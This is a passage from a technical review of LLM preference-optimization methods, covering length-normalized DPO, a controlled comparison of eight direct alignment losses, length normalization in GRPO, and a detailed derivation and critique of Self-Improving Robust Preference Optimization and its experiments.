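SimPO gets much worse without averaging for both the Base and Instruct models. For DPO, averaging adds 6 points for the Base model but lowers the Instruct model's score by 5. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the preference pairs for the Base model had a strong length bias, while winning and losing answers for the Instruct model were of similar length. That explains why averaging would not help the Instruct model, but not why it would hurt.

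Averaged DPO, usually called length-normalized DPO, became popular at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its models' training data and code. While developing Tülu 3, Ai2 tried DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO, and only the last improved on the checkpoint it started from (*Tulu 3*, 2024). *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) adopted the loss on Ai2's recommendation, with β = 5 for most of its models. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same loss and β to train Ai2's OLMo 2. *Limite 1B* (2026) also uses both for its own small model, on the grounds that a summed reward partly reflects length instead of quality.

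Direct comparisons in other papers have had mixed results. In *FuseChat-3.0* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B had an average benchmark score of 42.6 before preference training, 46.2 after DPO and 47.3 after length-normalized DPO. Averaging helped most in mathematics and code. But *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which gives some tokens more weight than others, found that adding length normalization to its method significantly hurt results on two chat benchmarks. The paper notes that normalization also lowers the effective β, so the length correction may not be the only cause.

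### A controlled comparison of eight methods

New direct alignment methods are usually published with results showing that they beat DPO. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025, published at ICML 2026), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues tested how much of this advantage remains when the methods are tuned equally. They compared eight methods, all starting from the same supervised model. For each method, they tried at least six values of β, usually with several learning rates, and reported the best result.

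The table shows two of their tests. On TL;DR, GPT-4o compared summaries from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reference summaries. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, a model judged answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a fixed baseline. Pairwise losses depend on the difference between two completions' scores, while pointwise losses push each completion up or down separately.

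| Method | Type of loss | Log-likelihoods | TL;DR win rate | ArenaHard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Pairwise | Averaged | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | Averaged | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| IPO | Pairwise | Summed | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| DPO | Pairwise | Summed | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | Summed | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Summed | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | Summed | 91.8% | 15.1% |
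| ASFT | Pointwise | Averaged | 87.2% | 13.5% |

On summaries, seven of the eight methods are within 2.4 points of one another. On ArenaHard, every pairwise method beats every pointwise one, and the same split appeared with Mistral 7B. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice between pairwise and pointwise methods matters most.

Averaging shows no such pattern, since methods that average come first and last. The two pairwise methods that average lead the two that sum by only about 2 points, with confidence intervals of nearly 2 points on either side. SimPO and ORPO also differ from DPO in having no reference model. The study did not run DPO or IPO with averaging, so it does not test the Cohere proposal. It does suggest that any benefit from averaging on ordinary chat data is small once each method is well tuned. It also casts doubt on whether the TL;DR task, which the Cohere group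 relied on heavily, can distinguish between methods.

### The same dispute in reinforcement learning

Length normalization became controversial again when developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Many use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of RLOO that generates several answers to a prompt and weights each by how its reward compares with the group's average. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a version that Ai2 runs after a DPO stage. Standard GRPO also divides each answer's loss by its length. The Cohere paper normalizes by length for a similar reason, but GRPO's division rescales the update without changing the log-ratios in the KL penalty.

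*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that dividing by length has the side effect of under-penalizing long wrong answers. If two wrong answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens, each token of the longer one receives a tenth of the penalty that each token of the shorter one does. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division, but this makes the updates noisier.

Dividing by length can also bias a model toward short outputs. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a model that lists the objects in an image. Early in training, short lists were more likely to score well, and the division gave each of their tokens more weight in the update, so the model learned to list too few objects. Switching to Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor removed the bias.

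Another alternative, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. Long answers then have more influence than short ones, and if wrong answers are longer than right ones, the balance between reward and penalty shifts. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were longer when training a small Qwen model with GRPO. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) concludes that neither way of averaging is fully satisfactory, because counting tokens equally ties an answer's influence to its length, and counting answers equally ignores how many tokens each contains.

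## Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization: training a model to revise its answers

CoPG and length averaging change the loss, but the model still learns only to give a single answer. Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization (SRPO) also teaches it to improve an answer it is shown, including its own. Choi and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. By then, Geist had joined Pietquin at the Earth Species Project.

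"Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization" criticizes DPO and IPO on two grounds. First, their solutions depend on μ, the distribution from which the dataset's completions were sampled. IPO rewards a completion for being preferred to a random one from μ, so a mediocre answer can score highly if most of the others are terrible. Second, models trained with these methods do not learn to correct themselves. A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so an early mistake tends to spread through the rest of the answer.

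Choi and colleagues teach revision with ordinary preference pairs, since each already contains a worse and a better answer to the same prompt. Supervised learning could teach it too, but would need many flawed answers paired with corrected versions, which are expensive to collect. A model trained this way might also learn to write the corrected answer straight from the prompt and ignore the flawed one.

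### The min-max objective

SRPO involves two policies. The first-answer policy, π, writes a completion y. The improvement policy, π†, sees the prompt and y, and writes a revision y′. If p(y′ ≻ y) is the probability that a person prefers the revision, the objective is

min over π, max over π†: E[p(y′ ≻ y)] − β KL(π† ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The improvement policy tries to make its revision win as often as possible. The first-answer policy tries to write completions that even the best reviser can hardly improve. Both pay a KL penalty. (The signs differ because one policy maximizes and the other minimizes.)

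Solving such a problem usually means training two policies against each other, which is hard to do at scale. Choi and colleagues turn it into a loss on a fixed dataset in four steps:

1. Hold y fixed. The improvement policy then has the usual problem of maximizing a reward under a KL penalty, with p(y′ ≻ y) as the reward. The exponential formula gives π†(y′|y) = π_ref(y′|y) exp(p(y′ ≻ y)/β) / Z(y).
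2. The best reviser achieves a value of β ln Z(y), so Z(y) measures how much room y leaves for improvement. The first-answer policy has to keep this value low under its own KL penalty. The same formula gives π(y) = π_ref(y) / (C × Z(y)), where C is a normalizing constant.
3. Write h(y) for the log-ratio of a first answer and h(y′|y) for that of a revision. Combining the two solutions to eliminate Z(y) gives p(y′ ≻ y) = β[h(y′|y) − h(y)] − β ln C.
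4. Swap y and y′ in this equation and subtract. C disappears, and since the two preference probabilities add up to one, 2p(y′ ≻ y) − 1 = β[h(y′|y) + h(y′) − h(y|y′) − h(y)].

The paper prints the last equation with h(y) and h(y′) the wrong way round, but its training loss is correct. As in IPO, a recorded win replaces the unknown probability with 1:

Joint loss = (1 − β[h(y⁺|y⁻) + h(y⁺) − h(y⁻|y⁺) − h(y⁻)])²

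Minimizing this makes the model more likely to write the better answer, both at the first attempt and when revising the worse one.

A second loss trains only the improvement policy. A completion compared with itself wins half the time, so the formula in step 1 also implies that p(y′ ≻ y) − 1/2 = β[h(y′|y) − h(y|y)]. The corresponding loss has one term for each completion the reviser might see:

Improvement loss = (1/2 − β[h(y⁺|y⁻) − h(y⁻|y⁻)])² + (1/2 − β[h(y⁺|y⁺) − h(y⁻|y⁺)])²

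Each term is the IPO loss with one of the two completions added to the prompt. The full SRPO loss is (1 − α) times the joint loss plus α times the improvement loss.

Every α strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the same solution. Choi and colleagues state that this also holds at 0 and 1, but it does not. With α = 0, the revision probabilities alone can satisfy every equation, so the loss can reach zero while the first-answer policy stays at the reference. With α = 1, the first-answer policy does not appear in the loss. For values in between, the improvement loss determines π†, and the joint loss then determines π.

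In practice, a single language model plays both roles. For the summaries, the revision prompt is the original prompt with the previous summary added under the label "example summary." The model's first answer is called the 0-revision, and feeding it back to the model gives the 1-revision, and so on.

### An example with three completions

The paper illustrates the first complaint with three completions, A, B and C. People prefer C to both of the others, to A 70% of the time and to B 75% of the time, and they prefer A to B 99% of the time. The reference model gives each completion a probability of one third, both as a first answer and as a revision, and β = 1.

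Step 1 gives the best reviser for each completion it might see:

| Completion shown | Z | Revises to A | Revises to B | Revises to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.56 | 35% | 22% | 43% |
| B | 2.15 | 42% | 26% | 33% |
| C | 1.43 | 32% | 30% | 38% |

B has the most room for improvement and C the least. Dividing each reference probability by Z and rescaling gives first-answer probabilities of 0.355, 0.257 and 0.388.

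Choi and colleagues then compared two datasets of 10,000 pairs. One sampled the completions evenly, while in the other B made up 70% of the completions and A and C 15% each. They plotted the trained policies without printing the numbers, but the ideal solutions are easy to calculate:

| Method | Sampling | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Even | 0.362 | 0.257 | 0.382 |
| IPO | Skewed | 0.392 | 0.256 | 0.352 |
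| DPO | Even | 0.405 | 0.069 | 0.527 |
| DPO | Skewed | 0.632 | 0.063 | 0.306 |
| SRPO | Either | 0.355 | 0.257 | 0.388 |

With skewed sampling, IPO and DPO rank A highest instead of C. Most comparisons now involve B, which A almost always beats, so C's advantage over A has little effect. SRPO still ranks C highest.

As in the CoPG paper's bandit, IPO's solution is a compromise between targets that depends on the mix of pairs. SRPO has separate log-ratios for each completion the reviser might see, so it can meet every target exactly, whatever the mix.

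The trained SRPO policies differed slightly between the two datasets. The researchers attribute this to the limited number of samples, but they also set α = 0, which leaves the solution undetermined and may have contributed to the difference.

### How far the independence goes

The example's preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model. In the example, a completion that beats A 70% of the time beats B 75% of the time, but under the model it would beat B 99.6% of the time. The violation matters because DPO's ideal solution does not depend on the sampling distribution when Bradley-Terry holds.

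Choi and colleagues argue otherwise, using a formula in which DPO's solution depends on a completion's log-odds of winning, averaged over μ. Under Bradley-Terry, however, the log-odds are R(y) − R(y′), so averaging over μ subtracts the same constant from every completion's score, and normalization removes that constant. When Bradley-Terry doesn't hold, the formula no longer describes DPO. For the evenly sampled data, it would give A 63% of the probability, whereas the DPO policy the researchers trained favored C.

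The objection is stronger against IPO, which averages probabilities instead of log-odds and so depends on μ even when the Bradley-Terry model holds. For DPO, how much the objection matters depends on how badly real preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model, and the paper does not measure this.

SRPO's solution still depends on the reference model, both through the KL penalty on first answers and through Z(y). Z(y) is an average over the revisions that the reference model would write, so y is compared with these revisions instead of the dataset's completions. Suppose the reference model revised everything to B 70% of the time and to A and C 15% of the time each. SRPO's first-answer probabilities would then be 0.384, 0.258 and 0.358, and its most probable first answer would switch to A, as IPO's did. Depending on the reference model instead of the dataset's completions is an improvement when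 the dataset comes from elsewhere, because a developer can choose the reference model. It helps less when the reference model wrote the dataset.

Li, Lan and Qi (2025), in *InSPO*, object to any dependence on the reference model. They prove that a policy conditioned on the rival answer can have an optimum that depends on neither the reference nor the formula used to score preferences. They also show that this conditioning brings no benefit when Bradley-Terry holds. But their theorem is about an objective without a KL penalty, and their training loss includes one, which makes the optimum depend on the reference again. That loss resembles SRPO's joint loss without the first-answer terms, h(y⁺) and h(y⁻), and with DPO's logistic function in place of the square. Li and colleagues give the model the rival answer only during training. In use, it answers directly, without revising, so the method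 adds no computation at that stage.

### Summaries of Reddit posts and news articles

For the main experiment, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 116,000 human-written TL;DR summaries and then trained it on 93,000 preference pairs with SRPO, IPO or DPO. They tested the models on 1,024 Reddit posts and 1,024 news articles from XSum, a dataset they had not used in training. GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one.

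On XSum, SRPO's win rate reached about 90% after five revisions, 15.2 points above DPO's. A sixth revision did not widen the lead. SRPO already led by 10.5 points on the first answer, so revising accounted for about a third of the final lead. On TL;DR, SRPO did best after four revisions, and its lead was smaller. DPO and IPO did not improve their summaries by revising on either dataset.

The paper's theory is about changing the source of the completions for the same prompts, but the XSum result, which the paper treats as evidence of robustness, comes from changing the prompts from Reddit posts to news. A direct test would train models on the same prompts with completions from different sources, and the paper does this only for the three-completion example.

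The baselines were also weak in two ways. Choi and colleagues took DPO's settings from the original DPO paper and did not tune them for this task, which may explain some of SRPO's lead on first answers. For revisions, they gave DPO and IPO the same prompt as SRPO. That prompt contains no instruction to improve the "example summary," which only SRPO was trained to do, and in the printed examples DPO and IPO mostly repeat the summary word for word.

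In the paper's printed examples, SRPO does change its summaries when revising them. One revised summary, of a post about caffeine supplements, adds the product's name and monthly cost. Another, of an article about tributes on graves, adds a minister's reason for rejecting a petition. These details are useful, but they make the summaries longer, and language model judges tend to favor long answers. For the article about graves, the DPO and IPO summaries both describe an unrelated court case about speeding points. Two models are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, so the paper probably prints the wrong outputs for that article.

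### Arena-Hard

The second experiment used more varied prompts and better-tuned baselines. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 53,000 conversations and then trained it on 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They tuned β and the learning rate for every method, and used length-averaged log-likelihoods for SRPO, DPO, IPO and RPO, which adds a supervised loss on the preferred completions to DPO. GPT-4o judged the answers to the Arena-Hard prompts.

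After one revision, SRPO won 56% of comparisons with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives SRPO's win rates against the other methods at the same number of revisions.

| SRPO's win rate against | DPO | IPO | RPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 53.67% | 51.10% | 51.30% | 63.1% |
| After one revision | 67.50% | 57.50% | 58.30% | 74.90% |

With 500 prompts, the sampling error is about ±4.4 points, so SRPO's first answers are clearly better than SimPO's but not distinguishable from those of DPO, IPO or RPO. SRPO's large first-answer lead over DPO on XSum did not recur in this comparison, where the researchers had tuned the baselines but also used a different task.

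The margins after one revision are well outside the sampling error. But only SRPO had trained its model to revise, so part of the margin may come from the other models' revisions making their answers worse. The table does not compare SRPO's revised answer with DPO's first one, which a developer choosing between the methods would want to see. Revising also means generating at least twice as much text. Further revisions lowered the win rates of all the methods, including SRPO, so the steady improvement on summaries did not extend to harder prompts.

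### Which part of the loss does the work

Choi and colleagues trained the summary model with α set to 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The improvement loss alone (α = 1) nearly matched the best result, while the joint loss alone (α = 0) did clearly worse. Combining the two losses helped slightly, mainly on XSum.

The joint loss is the part that comes from the min-max problem and defines a robust first answer. Since removing it hurt performance only slightly, most of the gains probably came from training on pairs with a completion in the prompt. Robustness may still have played a role, because the ideal improvement policy is also independent of μ. But with α = 1, the loss does not train first answers directly. They can improve only because the same network generates both first answers and revisions.

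*ARIES* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to an independent test, and it supports this reading. The researchers kept SRPO's improvement loss but replaced the joint loss with ordinary DPO, added supervised training on revisions, and used a prompt that explicitly asks for a better answer. The model then revised its own answers to new prompts, and the researchers made these into preference pairs for another round of training.

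They applied the method to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training round | Direct answer | With self-refinement |
|---|---|---|
| First | 32.7% | 50.2% |
| Second | 45.0% | 62.3% |

Revising added more than 17 points in both rounds, and the final result was 27.8 points above that of iterative DPO. Zeng and colleagues also tried an improvement loss derived from the Bradley-Terry model and found it about as effective. They concluded that training for refinement matters more than the particular loss. Their results are good evidence that models can learn to revise from preference pairs without SRPO's min-max argument. Because of the extra data and supervised training, though, it is impossible to tell how much the improvement loss contributed.

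### Nash-MD and online self-correction

SRPO is closely related to Nash-MD, a 2023 method by Munos and colleagues, including Geist and Gheshlaghi Azar. Nash-MD looks for a policy whose answers no other policy can beat on average. Choi and colleagues point out that SRPO's objective becomes the same problem if the improvement policy is not given the first answer.

The mathematics is much easier because SRPO's reviser sees the answer it is revising. It can respond to each completion separately, which gives the closed formula in step 1. A policy that doesn't see the answer needs a single response to everything the other policy might write, so its best response changes whenever that policy changes. Nash-MD therefore has to generate new text throughout training, and it relies on a learned preference model. Like SRPO's solution, Nash-MD's does not depend on the sampling distribution, so SRPO's advantages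 are offline training and the ability to revise.

Kumar and colleagues (2024) train self-correction with online reinforcement learning, rewarding the quality of the final answer. Choi and colleagues object that such a model can ignore its first attempt and just write a good second answer. They consider SRPO less prone to this because it rewards a revision for being better than the answer it revises.

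The difference matters less if preferences follow Bradley-Terry, because the revision most likely to beat any given answer is then always the one with the highest reward. SRPO's reviser could therefore also ignore the first answer when ranking possible revisions. In the three-completion example, the best revision depends on the answer shown (A is the best reply to B, but C is the best reply to A) because those preferences violate Bradley-Terry. The paper has no experiment comparing SRPO with either method.

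### SRPO in Command A

While training Command A to follow instructions, Cohere tried four preference methods: SLiC (an earlier direct alignment method), IPO, DPO and SRPO. It found that SRPO performed best across its evaluation tasks and chose a model trained with it, but gave no figures alongside that decision.

The data suited SRPO's stated strengths. The model generated two completions per prompt at different levels of randomness, and annotators rated them and often rewrote the better one. Cohere formed preference pairs from all these versions, so the data mixed model and human writing. However, Cohere was evaluating its own researchers' method, and without figures, outsiders cannot judge how large the advantage was or whether it came from better first answers or from revision.
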